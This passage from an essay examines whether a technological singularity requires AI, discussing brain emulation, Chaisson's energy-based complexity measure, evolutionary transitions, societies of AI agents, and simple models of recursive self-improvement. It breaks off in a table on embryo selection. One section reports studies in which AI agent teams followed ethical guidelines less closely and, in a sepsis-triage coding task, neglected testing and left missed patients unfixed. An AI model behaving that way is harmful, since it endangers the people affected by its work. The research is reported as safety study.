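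By November, another group had filled part of that gap. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, describes a digital fly in which researchers connected each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted it to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that recorded in living flies, which is much better evidence than lifelike movement.

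*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. Eon has a more ambitious plan to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Success would be surprising, because no one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future.

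### Would a singularity led by emulations be an AI singularity?

Suppose that, despite these obstacles, a laboratory emulates a mathematician's brain and runs a thousand copies at a hundred times normal speed, and the copies begin an intelligence explosion. This clearly fits Vinge's definition, but whether AI caused it depends on how "AI" is defined.

Someone who cares about what a mind runs on should count brain copies as artificial intelligence, because they are programs running on chips. Chalmers would have to agree, since he counts any system that thinks partly with non-biological parts as artificial. Someone trying to forecast the speed of events should count them too, since these minds are dangerous or useful because a company can copy them, speed them up and edit them. Few of the brain's biological limits would still apply.

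The answer changes if AI means a mind that people designed, because nobody designed the mathematician's way of thinking, and the engineers might not understand it. For questions of trust, where a mind came from may also matter more than the hardware it runs on. The copies would begin with one person's memories, loyalties and sense of right and wrong, which is why some people hope for emulations before superintelligent AI arrives. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations could provide trusted human thinking on a large scale at a critical time. But the copies would also inherit the competitive instincts that worried Vinge, and a thousand copies of one person would be an unusually narrow elite.

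The mathematician's successors might also become less human as they became more powerful. Vinge distinguishes weak superhumanity, which is a human-level mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, which is a better kind of mind. He asks whether a dog's mind would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. A faithful emulation would be only weakly superhuman, however fast it ran. To become strongly superhuman on its own, it would probably have to change the structure copied from the human brain, and each change would replace something inherited with something designed.

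Some projects already make the distinction between human and artificial intelligence less clear. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. If the model learned to predict brain activity without reproducing its causes, it would be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition. It would be closer to a person than the model trained on a diary, but it would still be an AI that had learned from people.

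### The dependence on hardware

Vinge himself provided an obvious objection to his broad view. In 1993, he said that awake computers, networks and interfaces all depended on improvements in computer hardware. In the annotated version of his essay, he adds that the biological route does too, "although in an indirect way". He does not explain how, but genetics provides a clear example. To find the variants that make up an embryo's score, researchers use computers to compare the DNA of very large numbers of people.

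Many of the alternatives depend on AI as well as on computers. Januszewski and Jain's team used AI to trace the fly's neurons, and speech implants rely on programs that have learned to interpret brain signals. But a program that traces neurons is a tool, not the greater-than-human mind whose arrival would make the singularity. On Vinge's view, the singularity doesn't require an artificial mind, though it still depends on machines.

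Vinge thought a singularity was more likely because there were several ways to reach it, but that reason is weaker if the routes share a requirement. If four independent routes each had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 76%. Suppose instead that all four needed the same hardware advance, which had a 50% chance of happening, and that each route then had an independent 60% chance. Each would still have a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one would succeed would fall to about 49%. These numbers are only illustrative.

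Shared hardware also affects which route is likely to come first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take one to two terabytes of memory. Scaling that estimate by neuron count gives more than a thousand terabytes for a human brain. Anyone who owned such a computer could also use it to train or run a very large AI, without first mapping a brain. Better hardware therefore brings AI closer at least as fast as it does brain emulation.

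Biology is the partial exception, because laboratories can already read embryos' DNA, and parents could go on selecting embryos for generations even if computers never improved again. They would use machines at every step, but the resulting minds would be human.

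## The case that it is one of many leaps in the history of life and the universe

Every route on Vinge's list leads to something new in human history, but the same event looks less unusual when the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson compares it with the history of the whole universe. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) uses "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone, including the formation of stars and galaxies, the origin of life, the first many-celled organisms, and the beginning of language. He thinks a technological singularity is probably already under way and traces its roots to the invention of farming, but he doubts that it is more fundamental than the others.

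A singularity in this sense doesn't require AI, since stars formed without it. The definition rests on a more interesting claim, that the coming change is the same kind of event as the earlier ones.

### Leaps driven by energy

Chaisson groups these events together because they all depend on flows of energy. A star collapses when it stops fusing atoms, a plant withers without light, and a city stops working without food and fuel. Each stays organised by taking in concentrated energy and releasing it in a less useful form, mostly as heat, which increases disorder in its surroundings.

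The same flow of energy can also create new kinds of order, as Chaisson explains in *Cosmic Evolution* (2009). When a pot of water is heated gently, small chance movements in the water die away. Above a certain rate of heating, some of them grow, and the water forms regular cells of rising and sinking liquid. Chaisson thinks that stars, organisms and societies have similar thresholds, where chance disturbances push them into a new structure that the energy flow then maintains. More complex structures are also easier to disturb, so one reorganisation makes the next more likely, and the process speeds up.

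To compare such different things, he needs a common scale. Total energy would not work, because any star would outrank any animal. He therefore uses *energy rate density*, the energy passing through a system per second per gram. He measures energy in ergs, and one watt is ten million ergs per second. The Sun gives off 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is 2. These are some of the values in Chaisson's 2012 chapter:

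| System | Energy rate density (erg per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.1 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Person riding a bicycle | 200,000 |
| Laptop | 280,000 |
| Human society | 500,000 |
| Average car | 1,000,000 |
| Boeing 747 | 27,000,000 |
| F-35 fighter jet | 82,000,000 |

The laptop uses 60 watts, or 600 million ergs per second, and weighs 2,200 grams. That works out to about 273,000 ergs per second per gram, close to Chaisson's figure.

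The values rise roughly in the order the systems appeared, and increasingly fast. Hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago used about 30,000 ergs per second per gram of body weight, early farmers 100,000, and people in today's most developed countries about 2 million. The values for machines have risen faster, from about 10,000 for early steam engines to 82 million for the F-35. Chaisson concludes that a technological singularity, by which he means a milestone, is near. He adds that his data are too rough to predict whether machines will merge with people, overwhelm them or exist alongside them.

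His chapter predates the present generation of AI hardware, but the same calculation applies to it. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* describes a 32-kilogram board with eight AI chips that use up to 1,000 watts each. Counting only the chips' power, the board uses up to 80 billion ergs per second, or 2.5 million ergs per second per gram, which is about 17 times the figure for a human brain.

A complete server scores lower, because it includes heavy parts that use little power. NVIDIA (2025) lists a DGX B300 server, with eight newer chips, at 14.5 kilowatts and 123 kilograms when it draws its power from a shared bar in the rack, which gives a score of about 1.2 million. The version with its own power supplies uses 15.1 kilowatts and weighs 168 kilograms, so it scores about 0.9 million, roughly a quarter less with the same chips. Both versions are built to run some of the most capable AI in the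 world, and they score about the same as a family car or the engine the Wright brothers built in 1903. NVIDIA already has a successor to these chips, called Rubin, in full production, but a somewhat higher score would hardly change that comparison.

### Testing the measure

The power supplies are a small example of a general problem, which is that an energy rate density can depend more on where someone decides the system ends than on the system itself. For society, Chaisson divides all the energy people use by the mass of their bodies alone. He counts the energy that runs cars and heats buildings but leaves out the mass of the cars and buildings. They weigh far more than a hundred times as much as the people, but even at that ratio, including them would lower society's score to about 5,000, a quarter of the figure for one human body.

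In *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, the physician Ken Solis (2023) reports an even more extreme case from Chaisson's 2001 book on the subject, which gives 100 billion for a Pentium II, a computer chip of the late 1990s. The chip used roughly 30 watts, so the figure implies a mass of about three milligrams, far less than its silicon weighs. By that figure, the Pentium II is 40,000 times as complex as the AI board.

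Solis mainly objects that Chaisson never tests the measure against an independent standard. Solis compares the measure to a new test for heart attacks whose inventor counts a heart attack only when the test detects one, so the test never appears to miss a case. The measure also often conflicts with people's firm opinions about complexity. A common soil bacterium can reach 10 million, about 67 times the human brain's score, while the average plant scores 900. Chaisson suggests that the bacterium's value is so high because it spends lean periods as a dormant spore and then grows very fast. But the gut bacterium *E. coli* forms no spores and can still reach a million.

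Human activities raise a similar problem. Chaisson gives 50,000 for playing the violin and 200,000 for cycling, and mentions the difficulty of balancing a moving bicycle. Solis points out that cycling uses so much energy mainly because it works the large leg muscles. Chaisson's figures also include energy wasted as heat, so efficiency lowers a system's score. If engineers got the same board to do the same calculations with half the power, its score would fall by half, even though the new design might well be more intricate.

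A review of the 2001 book in American Scientist (2001) objects that order increases with energy flow only up to a point, after which the energy starts to tear the system apart. A high value of the book's measure could therefore belong to a very complex system or to one that is breaking up, and the reviewer concludes that we cannot tell from the numbers alone that a brain is more complex than the Sun. The review still calls the measure a significant advance, because most writers on complexity never offer one that anyone can apply to real things.

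Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, replies that exceptions are inevitable in nature and that the overall trend matters more than exact values. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, because the values in his table span almost nine powers of ten, and a tenfold error in one of them would not hide the rise from galaxies to aircraft. But this defence does not help rank brains, cars and computers, whose values lie within a factor of ten of one another.

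### Complexity without intelligence

Chaisson proposes energy rate density as a measure of complexity, "not necessarily of intelligence", as he writes in a caption in the 2012 chapter. He does not claim that a fighter jet is more intelligent than its pilot. Good and Vinge, however, expected a singularity because of what superior minds could do. Energy rate density hardly rises and falls with intelligence, so it is probably not a useful proxy for it.

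Brains are the clearest test of Chaisson's scale. He gives a mouse's brain a value of about 100,000, two-thirds of the human figure, and notes that values stay roughly constant across mammals whose brains differ a thousandfold in size. Chalmers used the gap between a mouse and a person to define superintelligence, but that gap is very small on Chaisson's scale.

The same is true of computers. Suppose a company runs two identical servers at full power, one producing random numbers and the other designing better AI chips. Both have the same energy rate density, but only the second could contribute to an intelligence explosion. A Cray-1 supercomputer from the 1970s scores 320,000, slightly more than Chaisson's laptop of around 2010, so the figures barely reflect decades of progress in computing.

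A shortage of electricity might still slow a runaway, and society's energy use would probably rise if superior minds built new industries. But that rise would come after those minds had arrived, and it would look the same if ordinary people had built the industries. Chaisson therefore cannot use his figures to show that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would be unexceptional. He has to rely on the comparison with earlier leaps, which needs a better account of what the leaps have in common.

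### Major transitions and Kurzweil's epochs

Biologists have a stricter way to choose milestones. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry looked for steps that changed how evolution works. In a *major evolutionary transition*, formerly independent units combine into a new kind of individual, or living things acquire a new way of passing on information.

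Animal and plant cells are an example of units combining. Roughly two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside another cell. Its descendants are the mitochondria, which release energy from food. They have lost most of their original genes, some of which moved into the host's DNA, and can no longer live on their own. Natural selection now acts mainly on the combined cell, because neither partner can reproduce for long without the other.

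Language is an example of a new way to pass on information. Genes pass from parents to offspring, so a useful mutation takes many generations to spread. People can combine a limited stock of words, following some rules, to express an unlimited number of ideas to anyone who understands the language. Someone who learns which berries are poisonous can tell the whole camp the same day.

The formation of stars meets neither condition, so this list is much shorter than Chaisson's. It also gives a better basis for comparing events, because it identifies the mechanism they share. People who merged with machines might count as a new kind of individual. AI on its own might qualify as a new way to pass on information, since one copy of a program can inherit everything another has learned. But it would qualify even if it never became more intelligent than people. A major transition therefore differs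 from the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, although one event could be both.

The transitions in the series need not be equally important. There would have been no animals without complex cells and no science without language. Someone could accept that the singularity is the latest of many transitions and still think it will matter more than all the others.

Kurzweil's version does give one step a special place. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he divides the history of the universe into six epochs, mainly according to where it keeps its information:

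1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms and molecules.
2. Biology, with information in DNA.
3. Brains, with information in patterns of nerve cells.
4. Technology, with information in the designs of hardware and software.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence.
6. The spread of intelligence through the matter and energy of the universe.

Each epoch uses the products of the one before. DNA is a molecule, brains grow according to instructions in DNA, and people with brains invent technology. The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch, so Kurzweil can see it as part of a natural series without calling every step a singularity. But the fifth and sixth epochs are his forecasts. The first four are his way of dividing the past, and someone who divided it differently would predict a different next step.

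Chaisson avoids using information to gauge complexity because it is hard to define and even harder to measure. He has a point, at least about DNA. The human genome has 3.2 billion letters, while Chaisson gives about 133 billion for a lungfish, so counting letters would make the lungfish about 40 times as complex as a human.

### Continuity with a special role for AI

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that the singularity continues the acceleration of evolution and that AI is its main driver. Seeing the singularity as a continuation of evolution therefore doesn't require thinking that AI is incidental to it.

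The argument begins with the fact that evolution reuses what it has already produced. Many of the basic processes that build an animal's body are very old, and large changes often come from switching them on in new places or at new times. In one experiment, researchers activated *Eyeless*, a gene that normally helps start eye growth in fruit flies, in the flies' wings. Eye-like structures grew there, with light-sensitive cells but without the nerve connections needed for sight. Activating one gene was enough because the process for building an eye already existed. The more such processes evolution has accumulated, the more a small change can produce.

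Erden thinks this explains why life has become more complex at an increasing rate. Erden lists the first cells 3.5 to 4 billion years ago, complex cells 2 to 2.5 billion years ago, multicellular organisms about a billion years ago, vertebrates about 500 million years ago and the human genus about 3 million years ago. Erden argues that the later steps brought much larger gains in ability, but does not measure them, and uses "exponential" loosely for any process that speeds up by building on its own results. Inventors also recombine existing inventions, so Erden sees technology as a continuation of the same process.

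AI has a special role because it could take over the recombining. A scientist can master only a small part of human knowledge, but Erden expects an advanced AI to draw on all fields at once, keep what it learns, and use each discovery to find the next. It could also control the factories and laboratories that put discoveries to use.

Erden concluded that the machine learning of 2025 had no path to recursive improvement. A neural network trained on a new task tends to lose what it learned before, and engineers cannot easily take out one working part and reuse it elsewhere. Erden proposed new designs modelled on the way genes control development. Erden's conclusion was too pessimistic, as AlphaEvolve's work on training its own underlying model shows. Engineers can keep a discovery as code or text and use it to train the next model, even if the present one cannot safely absorb it.

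Erden's two main claims are compatible because similar events can have different causes. Complex cells and human language both count as major transitions, although the first involved a bacterium living inside another cell and the second involved apes developing speech. The next leap could likewise require AI even if many earlier ones did not involve it. Chaisson expects the next leap to involve machines, whether people merge with them, give way to them or learn to live with them.

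### Whether the word still says anything

If every milestone is a singularity, the word no longer identifies the event that Good and Vinge were arguing about. Good described a runaway in which designers produce better designers, whereas natural selection improved the first many-celled organisms over hundreds of millions of years, without design or aim. Ulam's sense of the word doesn't fit every milestone either, because there were no human affairs to transform when the first stars formed. Anyone who adopted Chaisson's usage would need another word for the runaway, and the question of whether it required AI would remain.

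Chaisson would probably answer that the others define the singularity too narrowly. He says he uses the word for milestones, not in its mathematical sense, and he tells believers in the singularity to "think bigger and broader". He could add that feedback is nothing new, since in his account each increase in complexity has made the next more likely. He writes that the differences between complex systems are "of degree, not of kind". Many earlier leaps could also have seemed, to an observer at the time, to surpass everything before them.

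This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the coming change must be unique in the history of the universe. It is less convincing as a reason to use one word for all such changes, because differences of degree can matter a lot. A change that takes ten years differs only in speed from one that takes a hundred million, but people would have to live through all of it. Chaisson accepts that the technological singularity may be central, and even threatening, to beings on Earth. He can consistently call it ordinary on the scale of galaxies, but people deciding how to prepare for it are concerned with its effects on Earth.

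He nevertheless concludes from the natural rise of complexity that people "should not and could not" halt the growth of machines. He hopes that people and machines will coexist, as plants and animals do. But the same chapter describes evolution as having few winners and mostly losers, and says that most complex systems have died out. If extinction is as natural as coexistence, being natural is no reason to welcome a change. A long upward trend also does not prove that people could not stop the growth of machines, especially if, as he insists, evolution is not a predictive science.

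## The case that the next leap will be a society of people and machines

Chaisson hopes that people and machines will coexist as separate kinds of thing, but Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect them to think together. These three belong to Paradigms of Intelligence, a research team at Google. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with a far larger number of AI agents, programs that use an AI model to pursue a task over many steps and can message one another. They call the familiar picture of the singularity, in which a single machine mind raises itself to godlike intelligence, "almost certainly wrong".

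### Thinking in groups

Evans and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for any great leap in intelligence, including those that were not runaways in Good's sense. They argue that earlier leaps came from new ways of thinking in groups, not from better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of the social group rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language let people build on what others had learned, so knowledge could accumulate across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored part of a society's thinking in records and procedures that outlasted the people who used them.

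Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. The system, they write, was "functionally more intelligent than he was". Perhaps one scribe recorded harvests, another recorded rations, and an official compared the totals before deciding how much to store. The city could then survive a bad year even if nobody could explain how the parts worked together. "More intelligent" here describes what the system could achieve and doesn't imply that the clay tablets understood anything.

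In their view, AI continues this history because language models learn from the writing that human societies produced. Agents can also form groups much faster than people can. An agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could start its own smaller group, which would disband once it solved that part. People would belong to these groups too. One person might direct many agents, or one AI might serve many people.

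If this is right, policies aimed at preventing a single all-powerful machine may target something that will never exist. Evans and colleagues would rather design institutions for agents. They think large groups of agents will need roles and rules like those of a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring program for bias.

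The idea of a thinking network is older than AI agents. The writer Peter Russell popularised the phrase "global brain" in the early 1980s, and in the 1990s the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and colleagues in Brussels tried to turn it into a working model. They compared the links between web pages to the connections between nerve cells, and proposed that links should grow stronger the more people used them, so that the web would learn from its users as a brain learns from experience. In this early version, people did almost all the thinking and the network connected them. The network that Evans and colleagues describe also includes machines that can reason.

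In *Rise of the humanbot*, Solé (2017) imagined a merger between one person and one robot. As they built up shared memories, their separate identities might blur and eventually disappear. The robot would only need to learn and communicate, and Solé thought evolutionary constraints might prevent people from ever building intelligent machines.

### Whether the pattern must continue

The primate example is weaker evidence than it looks. The link between group size and intelligence comes from the social brain hypothesis, which holds that individual primates became more intelligent to cope with the demands of social life. In a talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), Agüera y Arcas similarly argued that human brains began to grow when people banded together. At least one of the earlier leaps therefore did improve individual brains.

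Language and writing fit the argument better, but those leaps were social because nobody could enlarge, copy or edit a human brain. People who wanted to solve harder problems had to cooperate or write things down. AI developers can do all three to a program, so the earlier leaps give us no reason to think that the next one will need a society.

Evans and colleagues could reply that easy copying makes groups more likely, since a company with one capable agent will usually want to run thousands. This is a good reason to expect societies of agents, though the agents may also improve at the same time. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination as only one of four pathways from AGI to ASI.

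### Debate inside a single model

The essay's main experimental evidence comes from work that Evans and Agüera y Arcas helped carry out. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They suspected that this reasoning was more like a discussion than a monologue.

Researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. They then used another AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to search the models' working for four conversational behaviours: asking and answering questions, changing viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 offer one of the fairest comparisons because both were developed from the same base model. After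 allowing for the length of the text, R1's working was more likely than V3's to contain a question and answer (by 34.5 percentage points), a change of viewpoint (by 21.3 points) and a reconciliation (by 19.1 points). On one chemistry problem, R1's working included objections to its own assumptions, while V3's followed a single line of argument to a wrong answer.

This is only a correlation, since training could have made R1 both more accurate and more talkative. To test for a causal link, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model derived from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. One feature responded to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". The model attempted 1,024 puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a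 target. For example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening the surprise feature at every step raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

In another experiment, researchers trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded only correct answers in the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Its reasoning also began to include more questions and more conflicts between viewpoints, although the researchers rewarded neither.

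Before this training, Kim and colleagues also had some models imitate dialogues and others imitate monologues that correctly solved the same problems. After 150 steps, Llama-3.2-3B reached 40% with dialogues and about 18% with monologues. Qwen-2.5-3B also learned faster after imitating dialogues, but a version that had imitated neither eventually caught up.

These results make it likely that something associated with conversation helps small models solve puzzles, but it may not be debate. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results against the target much more often, which a person can do without imagining a discussion. Strengthening a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about four points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind. The much larger gain from surprise may therefore have come mainly from catching mistakes. Self-correction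 can go too far, though. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that isolated corrections early in a model's working are often associated with correct answers, while clusters of late corrections are associated with wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. In either case, every voice came from the same model and had access to everything the others had written. The experiment did not test what happens when separate agents lack information, duplicate work or pursue different goals.

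The experiment also creates a problem for the argument it is meant to support, because if a single model arguing with itself counts as a society, so would the one enormous mind that Evans and colleagues say will not arrive. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, argue that human-level AI may arrive as a society of agents rather than as one general-purpose mind. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their remark that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude".

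### Teams of separate agents

Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes tests of 260 combinations of models, tasks and forms of organisation, with the same tools and computing power for each. At the extremes, teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial problems that they could split among themselves, and 70% worse on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good at the task.

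Adding AI agents to a team can make it perform worse. In the tests in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy rose to a peak and then fell as agents were added, most sharply on reasoning tasks. Some of a team's advantage may come from specialised instructions rather than from having many members. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a team's performance with much less computation.

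Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concludes that adding agents mostly speeds up work and does much less to make harder problems solvable. If a problem needs an idea that a model cannot produce, a million copies of that model may all get stuck in the same place. However, the essay's introduction notes that many people credit a large swarm of agents with at least one striking success, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam says his conclusion rests on limited data and may change.

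In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were more effective at meeting business goals but followed their ethical guidelines less closely.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents had to write a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The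 agents therefore had to choose between saving more patients and staying within the budget.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models they tried, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two of the other models, and about one and five points for the remaining two. More capable models did not always do worse in teams. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

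Much of the difference on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents that had written one part of the program were less likely to test the whole, and when they noticed missed cases, less likely to try to fix them. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on this task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

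The remedies partly support Evans and colleagues. The most reliable one was to have the manager write a shared safety document and to give one agent the responsibility and authority to keep the whole system safe. The written rule and defined role make this a small institution of the kind Evans and colleagues recommend. More discussion did not reliably help, whether agents reviewed one another's work or used a group chat. Srinivasan and colleagues measured safety rather than ability, and tested only Claude models, so their results do not show that teams are less intelligent than single agents.

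### Merging into a new organism

Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors also draw on *symbiogenesis*, in which older organisms merge to form a new one. This is a stronger idea than a society, whose members can be close-knit without becoming a single living thing. Mitochondria, for example, descend from a bacterium that merged with another cell. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued that such mergers played a key part in the evolution of cells. Agüera y Arcas told his Harvard audience that they drive the creativity of evolution as a whole, and that random mutation and natural selection are only part of the explanation.

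His reason is that living things process information, so when two of them merge and cooperate, they become a parallel computer, which can do more at once than either could alone. In *AI Is Evolving*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika apply this to every major evolutionary transition. They attribute human intelligence to neurons working in parallel, and expect groups of AI agents to gain similarly from cooperation and the division of labour.

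In September 2026, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and Bratton helped organise a working group on whether symbiogenesis is a useful way to think about people and AI. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* reports that Evans found the approach promising and that Google paid for part of the meeting.

The approach groups mergers that biologists have reason to separate. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey distinguishes fraternal transitions, which join relatives, from egalitarian ones, which join unrelated partners. The cells of an animal usually descend from one fertilised egg, so they have little to gain by competing. A bacterium and its host can each benefit by harming the other unless something ties their reproduction together. Copies of one AI model resemble the cells of an animal, but people and AI would be more like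 the bacterium and its host.

Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* whether growing interdependence could eventually tie people and AI together. In a summary of the article under the same title, Bownds (2025) explains that competition between cultures could turn into faster competition between hybrids of culture and AI. Natural selection might then favour some hybrids over others, rather than acting on people alone.

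Rainey would call a combination of people and AI an individual only if such combinations varied, reproduced as combinations and passed on their traits, and some left more descendants than others. Dependence alone is not enough. People depend on language and teach it to each new generation, but Rainey does not think this has made humans and language a new evolutionary individual.

Today's language models don't pass the test either. Developers retrain and update them, and they influence the people who use them, but a person and a language model don't produce offspring together. Rainey thinks such systems could still change how humans evolve. For a new individual to form, AI systems might have to reproduce and evolve on their own before partnering with people. Alternatively, AI could become something children inherit as part of their development. For example, every child might grow up with a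 copy of the parents' AI and later pass on a modified version. If some pairs of person and AI left more descendants than others, natural selection could begin to shape the pair.

This would probably take many human generations, whereas Evans and colleagues say the intelligence explosion they describe has already begun. An evolutionary individual also needn't be more intelligent than its parts. People and AI could therefore become an individual in Rainey's sense without a singularity, or form a society that far outthinks any human without becoming such an individual.

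Merging might also be bad for people. According to a press release on Rainey and Hochberg's article, carried by the German science news service idw, many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy, including the one that produced mitochondria.

### Whether it would still be an AI singularity

Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds in the next leap to be non-biological. They imagine eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. With 800 billion agents, people would make up about 1% of the society.

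This makes their view much closer to that of Good's successors than their essay suggests. Genewein and colleagues already accept that a superintelligence could consist of millions of AI copies working together. If machines did nearly all the new thinking, the result would still be an AI singularity, but one organized differently.

Asking what would happen if people stopped taking part is more useful than counting them, because a small group can be indispensable. If a laboratory's agents chose the problems, ran the experiments and improved their own designs while the human owners only read the reports, the work would continue without the owners. If people still supplied judgment or skills that the agents lacked, progress would slow or stop when they left, so the leap would depend on both people and machines.

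Evans and colleagues write that humans will remain in the loop, mainly because no intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. That is a reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that people will keep contributing much to the thinking. They call mixed teams of people and AI "centaurs", a term long used for such teams in chess, where the human partner now adds little.

Even if the next leap were an AI singularity, anyone trying to control it would need to know whether it came from a single AI or a group. A regulator who tested only one Mythos Preview agent would not have known how many sepsis patients the team's program would miss. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, accepts that a person, an AI or a group might fill any role in such a system, but argues that a named person should be accountable for the whole system.

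## Which kinds of intelligence could improve themselves fast enough

Single machines, groups of agents, enhanced people and mixed societies could all, in principle, produce successors more capable than themselves. Some might do it in months, while others would need decades. Whether a singularity requires AI in practice depends largely on this difference in speed, because an improvement spread over several centuries gives people time to adjust their expectations.

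### A simple feedback model

Suppose an intelligence takes time T to produce a better successor, and each successor takes r times as long as its predecessor did to produce the next one, where r is constant. The steps then last T, rT, r²T and so on. If r is less than 1, infinitely many steps take a total time of T/(1 − r).

If the first round takes six months and r is 0.8, the next round takes 4.8 months, the one after that takes 3.84, and all of them together take 6/0.2 = 30 months. The tenth round lasts about 24 days. This is a stepwise version of hyperbolic growth.

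Human generations don't get shorter as intelligence rises, because a clever child grows up no sooner than other children. If one generation takes 25 years, later ones will too, so r equals 1, ten rounds take 250 years, and the total has no finite value.

| First round | r | Ten rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 6 months | 0.8 | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 0.9 | 3.3 years | 5 years |
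| 6 months | 0.99 | 4.8 years | 50 years |
| 6 months | 1 | 5 years | no limit |
| 25 years | 1 | 250 years | no limit |

A small error in estimating r can move the date by which infinitely many rounds would be complete by decades, but it changes the time for ten rounds much less. Machines with six-month rounds would complete ten in five years, 50 times as quickly as people, even if their rounds never got shorter. Their advantage therefore comes mostly from the short first round. They need an r below 1 only for a runaway in the strict sense, which happens by a finite date.

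The formula counts rounds but doesn't measure how much each one achieves. If the gains start small and halve each round, a machine could finish infinitely many rounds in 30 months and end up only a little better than it started.

It also assumes that every part of a round can get shorter. Suppose the first six-month round has five months of thinking and one month of waiting for experiments to finish, and only the thinking gets faster. The tenth round then takes 1.7 months instead of 0.8, and because no later round can take less than a month, infinitely many rounds can no longer fit before a finite date. If each round still brought the same percentage gain, progress would eventually become ordinary exponential growth.

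Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of AI's effective computing power into three factors. Better hardware multiplies it by about 1.5 a year, larger spending on hardware by 2.5, and more efficient algorithms by 3, which together give roughly a tenfold increase each year. An artificial researcher could work on algorithms immediately but would have to wait longer for better chips, which require factories and money. Even digital research takes time, since AI experiments tend to get larger as the field advances. For these reasons, Genewein and colleagues expect any hyperbolic growth to bend into an S-shaped curve well before it reaches infinity. They do not know where it would bend, and machines could far surpass people before it did.

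### Selecting people

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. Their paper, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, gives these average gains:

| Selection | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
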